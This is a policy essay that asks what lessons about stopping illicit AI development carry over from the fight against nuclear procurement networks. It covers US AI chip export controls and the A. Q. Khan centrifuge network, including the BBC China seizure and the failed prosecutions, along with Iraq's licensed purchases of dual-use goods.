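# Stopping illicit AI development: what transfers from the fight against nuclear procurement networks

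## What does it mean to stop illicit AI development?

Illicit AI development means building advanced AI with chips, software or computing services that a supplying country's law forbids the builder to have. In practice the dispute is mostly between the United States and China. American companies design the best AI chips, and since 2022 the United States has tried to keep many of them from China. People looking for a precedent usually turn to nuclear weapons. For about fifty years governments have used spies, licences, seizures, sabotage and sometimes air strikes to try to stop other states from secretly buying the parts for a bomb. Whether any of this carries over to AI depends on how similar the goods and the buyers are in the two cases.

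### Nonproliferation and counterproliferation

Nonproliferation is the wider system of treaties, norms and controls that keeps dangerous weapons from spreading. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025) lists the instruments of nonproliferation as treaties, international organisations, sanctions and export control arrangements. Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send listed items to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Counterproliferation is narrower and more aggressive, and uses active measures to stop a particular actor: intelligence work, intercepting shipments, cyber operations and, in the extreme case, force, as when American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

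The boundary between nonproliferation and counterproliferation is blurry even to the people who work on it. Christopher Ford (2018), then US Assistant Secretary of State, conceded in his speech *Nonproliferation with Attitude* that no official definition exists. He distinguished ordinary nonproliferation, which builds barriers, from counterproliferation, which targets individual transfers and the brokers, shippers and financiers who arrange them. *The Best Defense* (Ellis, 2003) describes a shift in emphasis under the George W. Bush administration, which relied less on treaties and gave active measures higher status.

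Ford also said that most successes stay secret because they rely on intelligence and on foreign partners who do not want publicity, and that it is often better for a smuggler to blame bad luck. This is plausible, and it makes the tools hard for outsiders to judge, because the public record leans towards failures too big to hide and successes that officials chose to disclose. One such success was the 2003 seizure of centrifuges that the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan was sending to Libya.

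### The American chip controls

US controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), issued rules that *A Seismic Shift*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the most expansive export control action in decades. The rules covered a technology and a whole country, whereas earlier measures had mostly singled out named Chinese firms such as Huawei. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out licence requirements for advanced computing chips, items bound for Chinese supercomputers and equipment to make advanced chips, and restricted American help to certain Chinese chip plants. BIS cited weapons, military planning and surveillance as its reasons. Nvidia, the leading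 chip designer, responded with versions for China that fell just under the limits, and BIS tightened the limits in 2023 to catch them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says it requires licences for chips going to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, and for most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also deleted a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which BIS had written in January 2025 and then declined to enforce.

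### Illicit according to whom?

All of this is American law, and it does not make buying a chip a crime in China. GamersNexus, a hardware-review outlet, travelled through Asia to trace the trade and met middlemen, users and repair shops who treated it as ordinary business. "In China, it's not an illegal market -- it's just a market," it said in *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025). GamersNexus is not a legal authority, but its observation fits how export law works. The US government can punish sellers and shippers within its reach, and Chinese officials have no duty to help.

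Nuclear buyers usually have a weaker legal position than buyers of AI chips. Nearly every state without nuclear weapons has promised by treaty not to acquire them, and every UN member state is legally required to act against a ship or company that the Security Council designates for breaking sanctions. No treaty or Council resolution forbids a Chinese company from owning an advanced chip. A "barred buyer" is therefore a state, company or group that the controlling government's law forbids from receiving an item, even if the purchase is legal where the buyer is.

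What counts as illicit also changes. Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any application to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, on conditions that include laboratory testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The presumption of refusal remains if the same chip travels to China from a third country, or if a Chinese-owned company wants it for a site abroad. So a Chinese-owned company might lawfully run H200s in Shanghai under a licence and have almost no chance of a licence for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. A customs officer can learn very little from the chip itself about whether a sale is illicit, because that depends on the paperwork.

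### Three kinds of barred buyer

China is a rival great power with far greater means than any other barred buyer. Its companies can spend openly on whatever is still legal. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington security think tank, noted $5 billion in recent orders for uncontrolled American AI chips. China also has its own chip industry, and it can retaliate. The Congressional Research Service reports that in July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

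A smaller sanctioned state, such as Iran or North Korea, has a treasury, diplomats and spies, but much less industry to make the goods at home. It has to buy them abroad, often through front companies (firms that pose as the real customer) and transshipment (sending goods through a third country to hide their destination). Ford complained in 2018 that both countries were exploiting the world's big trading hubs in this way.

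A terrorist organisation seems unlikely to train a leading model from scratch, because a non-state group has no territory for a large data centre and no power grid to run one. Its realistic options are to obtain a finished model that somebody else has leaked, lost or published, or to misuse a commercial service.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the problem differently. It proposes restraining great powers through mutual threats of sabotage and reserving nonproliferation for "rogue actors", which include both terrorist groups and small pariah states. Grouping these actors together makes sense when considering who might use a dangerous model, but it is less helpful for choosing tools, because a pariah state can hide a building full of chips and a terrorist cell probably cannot. CNAS argues that measures against smuggling to China would also help against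 rogue states and non-state groups. That is reasonable for chips, but such measures do little to stop a group that only needs to download a model.

The best-known nuclear procurement cases involve states like Libya, Iran and North Korea, but the chip controls aim mainly at China, so success against Libya is weak evidence that similar efforts would work against China.

### What a bomb needs and what a model needs

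A uranium bomb programme starts with ore, which mills refine into a powder called yellowcake. Chemists turn the yellowcake into a gas. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for a typical weapon. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, a tube that spins so fast that the slightly heavier atoms drift towards its wall. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

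Centrifuges in turn need special materials and parts, among them very strong steel or aluminium alloys, carbon fibre, vacuum equipment and precise electrical supplies. Many of these have ordinary industrial uses, which gives a buyer cover. Last comes the weapon itself: a workable design, people who can shape the metal and build the rest of the device, and some means of delivery. (Plutonium, made in reactors, offers another route to a bomb.)

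A frontier AI effort, one that aims to match the most capable models of its day, has a shorter list of inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical ones: data, algorithms and compute (the processing power used to train or run a model). Skilled people have to bring them together. Compute comes from specialised chips wired into a cluster, in a data centre with a large supply of electricity. CNAS estimated in October 2023 that a single laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to build a frontier model, and leading developers have used more compute since.

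Training then runs the data through the model repeatedly, adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. This stage of development uses the most compute. The adjusted numbers are called the model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model, which takes much less compute than training it.

### Is training a model like enriching uranium?

Sastry and colleagues compare producing enriched uranium with producing an AI model. Mining produces yellowcake, and enrichment turns it into low- or high-grade uranium. Fabrication produces chips, and training on them yields a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, lead to products with safe and harmful uses, and involve quantities that an inspector could measure. They find the comparison encouraging because governments already track nuclear material with serial numbers, inspections and remote monitoring,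 and might track chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way.

They then correct this picture in a footnote. Enrichment changes the uranium, whereas training processes data and leaves the chip unchanged. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. If that is right, the accounting systems for uranium are a poor guide to controlling chips. The long struggle to control centrifuges and their parts is a closer precedent, though a much messier one.

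Differences between the goods also limit the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards have a harder time finding them, and much of what nuclear inspectors do depends on matching radiation to the known chemistry of uranium and plutonium. Enriched uranium also has fairly few uses, whereas a capable model has many, so possessing a model reveals less about intent.

Model weights are the deepest difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear history suggests that information about weapon design is often not enough to produce a weapon, because the holder still needs the material and the practical skill. But someone with moderate expertise could use published weights to skip the huge cost of training. In this respect, weights are more like enriched uranium than a weapon design, except that they can be sent electronically. Sastry and colleagues see this as a reason to put controls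 in place before dangerous weights become widely available, and they note that the nuclear system instead grew piecemeal in response to one crisis after another.

They still give that system some credit for the low rate of proliferation and the absence of any nuclear terrorism, while acknowledging that North Korea built up its programme partly through illicit networks. Some credit seems fair, but it is difficult to tell how much from the small number of nuclear states, since many countries never seriously tried to get nuclear weapons.

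### Four properties that decide what can work

The tools that can stop an item depend largely on how visible and scarce it is, how easily it can be copied, and how widely it is used for civilian purposes. Sastry and colleagues use a slightly different set of properties (detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain) to argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Their set omits civilian use, which causes much of the resistance to chip controls.

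| Item | How visible | How scarce | How easily copied | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Radioactive, so instruments can find it | Few plants make it | Impossible to copy | Mainly reactor fuel |
| Centrifuge parts | Often look like ordinary industrial goods | Several makers for most parts | Slowly, with good workshops | Broad for many parts |
| Weapon designs | Hard to trace once leaked | Secret, with some leaks | Easily, but a design alone is not a bomb | Almost none |
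| AI chips | Hard to spot in a parcel, easier in a large cluster | Very few makers | Only with an advanced chip industry | Very broad |
| Model weights | A computer file | Scarce only while the holder keeps them secret | Perfectly, at almost no cost | Very broad |

Chips are easier to detect in large numbers. A cluster of many thousands draws enough power to be conspicuous, though an observer can't tell from the power use alone who is using it or for what. An observer would see almost no sign of a few dozen chips in a crate.

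Judged by the number of suppliers, AI chips look like a better target for controls than dual-use nuclear goods. Some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, whereas Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between six and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting states that agree on common rules for nuclear-related sales. But this advantage lasts only until a barred buyer learns to make the restricted goods itself, and a ban gives it a reason to learn. That is why some argue that supply controls can only delay such a buyer.

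Controlling a technology does more economic damage when it has many civilian uses. A licence rule for centrifuges affects a small industry, while one for AI chips affects cloud providers, universities, carmakers and foreign governments that want their own data centres, and the seller loses one of its largest markets. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip it had restricted months before, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia's chief executive has said he plans to sell China a more advanced chip.

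## How did the Khan network sell centrifuges, and what stopped it?

If an AI chip is like a centrifuge, the closest nuclear precedent for a chip-smuggling ring is Abdul Qadeer Khan's network. It bought parts for Pakistan from the mid-1970s, later sold them to Iran, Libya and (by Khan's confession) North Korea, and collapsed within a few months of October 2003. Western intelligence agencies knew about Khan for most of that time, so people still disagree about whether the case was a triumph or a scandal.

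### From buyer to seller

Khan earned a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium and in May 1972 joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Security was lax. According to *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), he repeatedly visited Urenco's plant at Almelo without clearance, and in 1974 he was assigned to translate secret documents on the newest German centrifuges and had sixteen days alone with them. After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister that September to offer his help, and was told to stay where he was and learn more. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), he took copied blueprints and the contact details of nearly a hundred suppliers when he left for Pakistan in December 1975.

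The list of suppliers may have been as useful as the drawings. Pakistan couldn't make most of the parts, so Khan's buyers went to the European firms that already made them for Urenco. Gordon Corera, a BBC correspondent who wrote a book about the network, said in a Carnegie Council talk, *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), that the buyers would ask the price of a part and then offer perhaps 50% more, which gave the supplier a reason to keep quiet. Two Dutch companies delivered 6,200 unfinished rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. Their government had asked them not to, but it had no export ban to invoke. By the mid-1980s Pakistan could enrich enough uranium for a weapon.

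Around then Khan began ordering about twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and Western agencies reportedly could not work out why. He was also replacing his first centrifuge model, the P-1, with the P-2, which spins faster because its rotor is made of very strong steel instead of aluminium. That left him with surplus P-1 parts to sell.

Iran was the first big customer. In a Dubai hotel room in 1987, Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of designs. Khan was not there and received less than a quarter of the money. Corera thinks the deal was driven largely by European businessmen who had profited from Pakistan and wanted another client. Iran returned in the 1990s to buy centrifuges. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who became the network's chief organiser, later told Malaysian police that he had shipped two containers of used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995.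 The payment, again about $3 million, arrived as cash in two briefcases, according to a press release from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004).

Much less is known about North Korea, which denies buying anything. Khan seems to have traded enrichment technology for North Korean missiles. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, puts the delivery at around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. Iraq turned down an offer in 1990 because its officials suspected a sting.

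The extent of the Pakistani state's involvement is still disputed. Khan's laboratory had its own access to cargo planes and faced no customs inspection, and in 1999 the government published an advertisement that listed gas centrifuges among nuclear goods for export. Khan said in his confession that he had acted without authority, but few outside experts believe him. Corera thinks the state's involvement varied from deal to deal. In his view, officials probably had a good idea of the North Korean barter, while the sale to Libya looked more like private business.

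### An enrichment plant in pieces

Libya was slow to buy from the Khan network. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, Khan offered Libya centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a senior official decided the work was beyond the country's means. Libya bought some information around 1990 and felt it had overpaid. It returned to the network in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more. Libya received two sample P-2 centrifuges in September 2000, then ordered 5,000, raised the order to 10,000, and asked for all the supporting equipment.

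In this turnkey sale, the network would supply a whole plant, ready to assemble, and technical help afterwards. A P-2 has roughly a hundred different components, so the order came to about a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005), describe how the network divided the work among about half a dozen main workshops. Turkish firms assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. A South African company built the pipework that feeds uranium gas into the machines and draws it out. A Malaysian factory made fixed aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of the total.

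Each workshop imported metal or subcomponents, made its few parts and sent them to Dubai with a false end-user certificate. In this document, a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what. Dubai's free zone imposed few controls on goods passing through. The network repacked the parts there and sent them on to Libya.

The work could look ordinary to the people doing it. The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), had about 30 permanent staff, who believed they were filling an order from Dubai's oil and gas industry. They machined 14 types of part from 300 tonnes of aluminium, bought in Singapore in grades that no export control covered. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant sent by Tahir, took back the drawings after each job and said he was protecting trade secrets. When police later showed photographs of the parts to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts could not say for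 certain that the parts were for a centrifuge.

The police had some reason to be lenient with SCOPE, since the prime minister's son owned its parent company, according to Breivik and Toft. American officials reportedly doubted that SCOPE's staff were innocent. The experts' difficulty is easier to believe, because a casing or flange for a centrifuge looks much like one for a water-treatment plant.

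The weakness in this division of labour was that nobody made the rotors. The South African company tried but gave up because it could not get the special steel. The IAEA found that Libya never received any rotating parts for its P-2s, so it had mostly boxes of casings and fittings. Albright and Hinderstein still thought that Libya might have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. Chip smugglers have an easier job here, because AI chips leave the factory finished.

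### How the agencies got inside

The Libyan order made the network easier to spy on. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan was a difficult target, but an order for a million parts generated calls, emails and invoices between Dubai, Malaysia, Europe and South Africa. The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) used a British government review and interviews with officials to reconstruct what the intelligence agencies learned. By April 2000 they had evidence that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. Five months later they knew that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. By March 2002 they had traced its base to Dubai and its production to Malaysia.

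George Tenet, the former head of the CIA, said afterwards of Khan, "We were inside his residence, inside his facilities, inside his rooms." Some of this intelligence came from intercepted communications. Some came from moles, who RUSI reports were in the network by the time of the seizure.

American RadioWorks, a public-radio documentary unit, reported in 2008 that David Albright, a former weapons inspector, and others had speculated that three members of the Tinner family were intelligence sources who had been promised immunity. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. His son Urs ran production at SCOPE from April 2002, and another son, Marco, owned a firm that supplied some of the factory's machines. Urs left the factory in October 2003, the month of the seizure, and took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him. This is consistent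 with his being an informant, though a smuggler covering his tracks would have done the same.

### From Taranto to Islamabad

In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip that a shipment would soon leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. It was the factory's fourth. American satellites followed it, and in Dubai the network loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter. On 4 October, after passing through the Suez Canal, the ship made an unscheduled stop at the Italian port of Taranto. American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The Malaysian police list of the contents covers nine kinds of aluminium part and more than 25,000 pieces, among them 2,208 centrifuge casings. (Albright and Hinderstein credit the seizure to the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement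 among states to intercept weapons cargo, but others dispute that.)

The two governments kept the seizure secret for weeks while they acted on it. On 10 November officers from the CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, took their evidence to the Malaysian police, who detained Tahir that month. They also presented it to Libya, which had been in secret talks with them since the spring. Even during a joint team's visits to Libya, the last in December, the Libyans were reluctant to disclose everything they had. On 19 December Libya publicly renounced its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

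In January 2004 American, British and IAEA teams began to take apart about 500 tons of nuclear equipment. The Libyans also handed over two plastic shopping bags containing drawings and notes for a Chinese-designed warhead.

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had seen American evidence against Khan some months earlier at a New York hotel, but he acted only after Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, called to say that Washington would go public within weeks. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004. Musharraf pardoned him almost at once and confined him to his house.

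### Why did Libya give up?

American officials involved in the episode told the Los Angeles Times that the seizure finally persuaded Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, to disarm. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official at the time, instead credited what was in effect the invasion of Iraq. He argued in The Washington Times (2004) that Gaddafi decided to come clean once President Bush had shown how dangerous it was to be a rogue state with such weapons.

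The seizure can't have started the process, because Gaddafi's son approached MI6 in March 2003, seven months before the BBC China reached Taranto. The invasion also began that March, which supports Feith's case. But Libya had been trying to repair its relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely for trade and investment, and in the talks Gaddafi wanted an assurance that economic sanctions would end. Feith himself said Gaddafi had spent many years trying to get off the list of rogue states. The war probably sped up a decision that Libya was already moving towards.

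The seizure seems to have had the narrower effect of making it much harder for Libya to win better relations while keeping at least part of its programme. Libya appears to have hoped for both, since it kept buying while it negotiated, and the last Malaysian shipment left five months into the talks. The five seized containers of centrifuge parts also let the Americans and British show what they knew without revealing how they had learned it.

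Libya was also giving up a programme that barely worked. It had paid $100 million by the CIA's estimate, or $200 million by the Libyans' own. It had never completed a cascade, the linked set of centrifuges that enriches uranium, and inspectors found the P-2 parts still in their boxes. A buyer with a working programme, or with less to gain from the West, might have carried on after losing the same five containers.

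### What the watchers missed

One container of P-2 components stayed aboard the BBC China and reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA confirmed the delivery in a footnote to its May 2004 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004), which said that the authorities who seized the ship's cargo had missed the container. IAEA officials told Arms Control Today that it had been on the same ship. A nuclear expert familiar with the investigation said that the parts came from Turkey by way of Dubai, according to a Reuters story in Business Recorder.

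Tahir had told the Malaysian police something similar before that container turned up. He said a Turkish supplier's goods had gone through untouched on the BBC China, and that two weeks later he had sent Libya another load, of electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, without any trouble. The goods he said were on the ship were for Libya's machine shop, so they may not be the ones in the IAEA's container. Either way, the agencies had much better information about the Malaysian parts than about the Turkish ones. The shipments they missed did no harm, because Libya had changed its mind by March and reported the container itself.

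Missing the South African branch was a much bigger failure. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that it began at a dinner in Dubai in 1999, where Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer living in South Africa, a $1 million commission to find someone who could build "certain pipe work systems". Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, an old acquaintance from South Africa's abandoned nuclear programme. Meyer's company, Tradefin, spent three years building a two-storey steel system to feed gas through 1,000 centrifuges, in an open part of the factory where any visitor could see it. By mid-2003 Meyer had tested the system, taken it apart and packed it into 11 containers. He was waiting for a shipping address, which he never received.

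Tahir did not mention any of this to the police. American investigators in Libya found a lathe that had once been at Tradefin, and in December 2003 they asked South Africa to look into the company. The South African police at first found only records of the lathe. Wisser urged Meyer to melt everything down, but Meyer refused, and his lawyer said Meyer thought of the system as a work of art. Police opened the containers on 1 September 2004, almost a year after the seizure at Taranto.

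### Watch the network or close it?

The argument over whether to watch Khan or stop him began before he started exporting. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American intelligence officials wanted to see what he would do next, so they twice persuaded the Dutch authorities not to arrest him. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned two years later because he had not been properly served with a summons. By then the United States needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and had little wish to press the matter.

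Officials had the same argument again in 2000, when the agencies could see much more. Robert Einhorn, who worked on counterproliferation at the State Department until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States could have shut down the network "as we knew it" whenever it chose. He said officials had to choose between stopping it then and watching it longer so they could eliminate it completely later, and that they chose to wait.

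The CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, had a practical reason to wait, because acting on intelligence can reveal where it came from. A former officer said that this could mean losing a collection system worth millions of dollars or an irreplaceable source. Acting against Khan was also politically difficult. He was a national hero in Pakistan, and after September 2001 Washington needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda. Corera told the Carnegie Council that officials considered blowing up plants in Malaysia and decided against it.

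George Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, could not see what the agencies had gained by waiting, given what Iran and perhaps North Korea had received. John Wolf, then the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, called the operation "a textbook case of government doing things right". One way to judge between these views is to compare the deliveries that the IAEA, Laufer and RUSI describe with what the agencies knew at the time. The Los Angeles Times is the main source for what they knew.

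| When | What the customer received | What Western agencies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 to mid-1990s | Iran: designs, then more than 2,000 centrifuge parts and sub-assemblies | The CIA had reports of centrifuge aid by 1989; officials later thought the link had lapsed |
| 1997 | Libya: 20 P-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for 200 more | Little; the serious effort against the network came later |
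| About 2000 | North Korea: around two dozen centrifuges | Signs since late 1998 of a trade in enrichment technology for missiles |
| September 2000 to February 2001 | Libya: two P-2 centrifuges and about two tonnes of uranium gas | Khan was supplying a customer, probably Libya |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Libya: a machine workshop and the warhead drawings | The network was under close watch; it is unclear whether anyone knew of the drawings |
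| December 2002 to 2003 | Libya: P-2 parts in large quantities, but no rotors | By mid-2002, that Khan was central to Libya's programme |

Iran got most of its goods before the deliberate stake-out began, and went on to build its enrichment programme from this start. Einhorn recalled that officials knew Khan travelled a lot but assumed he was buying, not selling. Perkovich's complaint about Iran therefore applies mainly to the 1980s and 1990s, when governments misread the evidence or had other priorities. The harm from waiting after 2000 was mostly the deliveries to Libya, and the United States eventually got the hardware among them.

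Libya returned its set of warhead drawings, but the IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form. Corera said that members of the network began copying centrifuge designs onto CDs in Dubai in 2002. Nobody has established where all the copies went.

Three years of surveillance did not uncover the whole network. The agencies missed its South African plant, which they found through a lathe in Libya after Libya had decided to cooperate. In the summer of 2002, members of the network realised that somebody was watching and began to shred papers and delete emails, so from then on the agencies were losing evidence while they gathered it.

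Einhorn's claim also has a weakness. It covers the network only "as we knew it", so workshops that nobody had found could have stayed open. Nor was it enough to remove Khan from his laboratory, as Musharraf did in March 2001, partly over suspicions of proliferation. The trade continued from Dubai, and the largest shipments to Libya came later.

Waiting in 2000 and 2001 therefore seems defensible, but the later delay is harder to justify. The agencies had known about the Malaysian factory since at least March 2002, and it sent three consignments to Dubai before they seized the fourth. Seizing the first, in December 2002, would have produced much the same physical proof, although Libya had not yet asked to talk and might have reacted differently.

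### Why so few people went to prison

Breivik and Toft counted about fifteen people charged in eight countries by early 2007, with sentences ranging from fines to seven years in prison. A year later, however, American RadioWorks reported that nobody from the network was in jail. Apart from three businessmen in South Africa, courts had dealt with only one person, a man in the Netherlands who had served four months. Meyer gave evidence in exchange for having charges dropped. Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges made plea agreements that spared them prison. In Germany, the trial of Gotthard Lerch, Khan's alleged chief contact in Europe, collapsed after the judge accused prosecutors of misconduct. German and Swiss courts later convicted Lerch and the Tinners, but their time in custody had already covered most of the sentences.

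Part of the problem was proving what a supplier knew. Someone who made pipes or flanges could say he thought they were for an oil company, and the network had worked hard to make that plausible. The penalties were also light. Corera said earlier associates of Khan had typically received sentences of a year or two, while the contracts could be worth millions.

Secrecy did as much damage, because prosecutors have to show evidence in court and much of this evidence came from intelligence services that wanted to keep it hidden. Centrifuge parts that mattered to the Swiss case against the Tinners were at an American laboratory in Tennessee. According to Albright, US officials let journalists see the parts but repeatedly refused to let Swiss prosecutors see them. In South Africa, the US Department of Energy would give evidence about Tradefin's equipment only if the trial was secret. The court ordered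 a secret trial, but a newspaper and free-speech groups had the order overturned. The plea agreements followed soon afterwards, and Albright suspected that the two events were connected.

No international court could try the smugglers, so each country had to build its own case from evidence scattered across several others. Pakistan questioned its own scientists but prosecuted none of them, and it let foreign investigators question Khan, the most important witness, only in writing. By early 2005 European officials were seeing signs that parts of the network were again buying high-strength aluminium for Pakistan.

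## Did export controls catch nuclear buyers?

Export controls caught some nuclear buyers, mostly when the goods had little use outside a weapons programme. They did much worse with ordinary industrial equipment. Iraq bought a great deal of it in the 1980s, often with a licence. Governments then tightened their rules, but the Khan network still found grades of aluminium that no list covered.

### One order, from enquiry to delivery

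In late 1989 the US government approved the sale of two grinding machines to a military buyer in Pakistan that was on the Energy Department's nuclear watch list. The machines cost $1.5 million and could make critical parts for a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes the case.

The manufacturer gets the first chance to refuse an order like this. Its sales staff can ignore the enquiry or ask what the machine is for. If they want the business, they check the machine against a control list, which describes sensitive goods in technical detail. A listed machine needs a licence. Under a catch-all control, an unlisted machine may also need one if the exporter knows or has reason to know that it will go into a nuclear weapons programme. The catch-all therefore depends heavily on what the seller knows and is willing to admit.

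The government gets the next chance to catch an illicit buyer when the exporter applies for a licence, often with an end-user certificate from the buyer. In the American system of the time, the Commerce Department was supposed to pass nuclear-related applications to the Energy Department. Either could send a doubtful case to a working group of several agencies, and a dispute could in theory go to the president. Officials considered the stated use, the machine's value to a bomb programme, the country's record and whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. They could also ask the local US embassy to visit the buyer before deciding.

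Officials first refused the Pakistani order because they thought the risk of diversion was too high. They changed their minds after the exporter argued that diversion was unlikely and the Energy Department concluded that a machine's ability to make weapon parts did not mean the buyer would use it to make them. The working group had earlier opposed selling measuring equipment worth less than $10,000 and Kevlar fabric worth less than $2,000 to the same buyer.

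Customs officers can still stop a machine that lacks the right licence, but after delivery officials can only check where it went and how the buyer is using it. The Pakistani licence required the exporter to send regular reports on the grinding machines, but Commerce officials told GAO they had never received one.

The visits to buyers were weak too. Embassy staff usually lacked the technical knowledge to recognise a diversion, and they often sent local employees to inspect facilities in those employees' own country. In 1991 and 1992, about 39 per cent of the nuclear-related visits made before licensing in eight countries of particular concern were to buyers the Energy Department had already identified as a nuclear risk.

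### How Iraq shopped

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to dismantle its weapons programmes, and IAEA inspectors checked what Iraqi officials told them against the records of suppliers and intelligence agencies. As a result, Iraq is the best-documented nuclear buyer of the period. In *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Albright (2001) used this evidence to describe how Iraq's buying worked.

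Iraqi engineers knew they could not make the parts for a modern centrifuge, so they decided to buy parts for 50 centrifuges from European companies, along with the equipment and materials to make many more at home. They gave drawings of single components to four companies in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Some of these companies were also selling Iraq machine tools, so the Iraqis could ask for the components as samples to test a tool's output.

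Small companies were particularly easy to win over. H+H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, had sales of about 1 million Deutschmarks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million Deutschmarks for machines to make thin steel tubes for missiles. H+H later agreed to supply a machine tool for centrifuge rotors, introduced the Iraqis to German centrifuge experts and bought other equipment for them. Albright describes legal but very profitable trade as a deliberate first step, since a supplier that depends on a customer finds it harder to refuse an awkward request.

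The Iraqis also hid the pattern of their orders. Khidir Hamza, who ran the work on the weapon itself, recalled that the head of Iraq's atomic energy body divided shopping lists among several ministries so that nobody could trace them. His account appears in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*.

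But much of the buying was done openly. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the United States approved 771 licences, worth $1.5 billion, for dual-use exports to Iraq between 1985 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. Another 362 applications, worth $469 million, failed. The New York Times reported that only about $500 million of the approved goods were shipped.

Most of these goods had nothing to do with a bomb, but some went to the people building one. In fiscal years 1988 and 1989, the United States approved 23 licences for computer equipment for organisations that the UN later linked to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Three covered personal computers for the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the programme's headquarters. A US government assessment found that Iraq may have used such computers for weapon design.

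### Why did licensing fail?

The simplest explanation is that the US government did not want to refuse most of these sales. A later GAO report found that no national security controls limited dual-use exports to Iraq, and that few foreign policy controls applied until August 1990. An official in the first Bush administration told the Los Angeles Times that the sales were legal and "a reflection of this nation's foreign policy".

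Even an official reluctant to approve exports might not have seen the worst cases. The Commerce Department did not always refer applications to the Energy Department as the regulations required. Energy withheld from the working group about 80 per cent of the applications it received for buyers of nuclear concern, mostly because it thought the goods had little technical importance. The Defense Department and the arms control agency therefore had no chance to object to many of these applications.

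Some buyers were not well hidden, so front companies don't fully explain what export controls missed. The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* identifies one such buyer as Nassr, an Iraqi state enterprise that bought for a chemical weapons site and ran ammunition plants. Nassr was also behind the H+H contract. Its parent ministry, run by Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, was generally in charge of missiles and chemical weapons.

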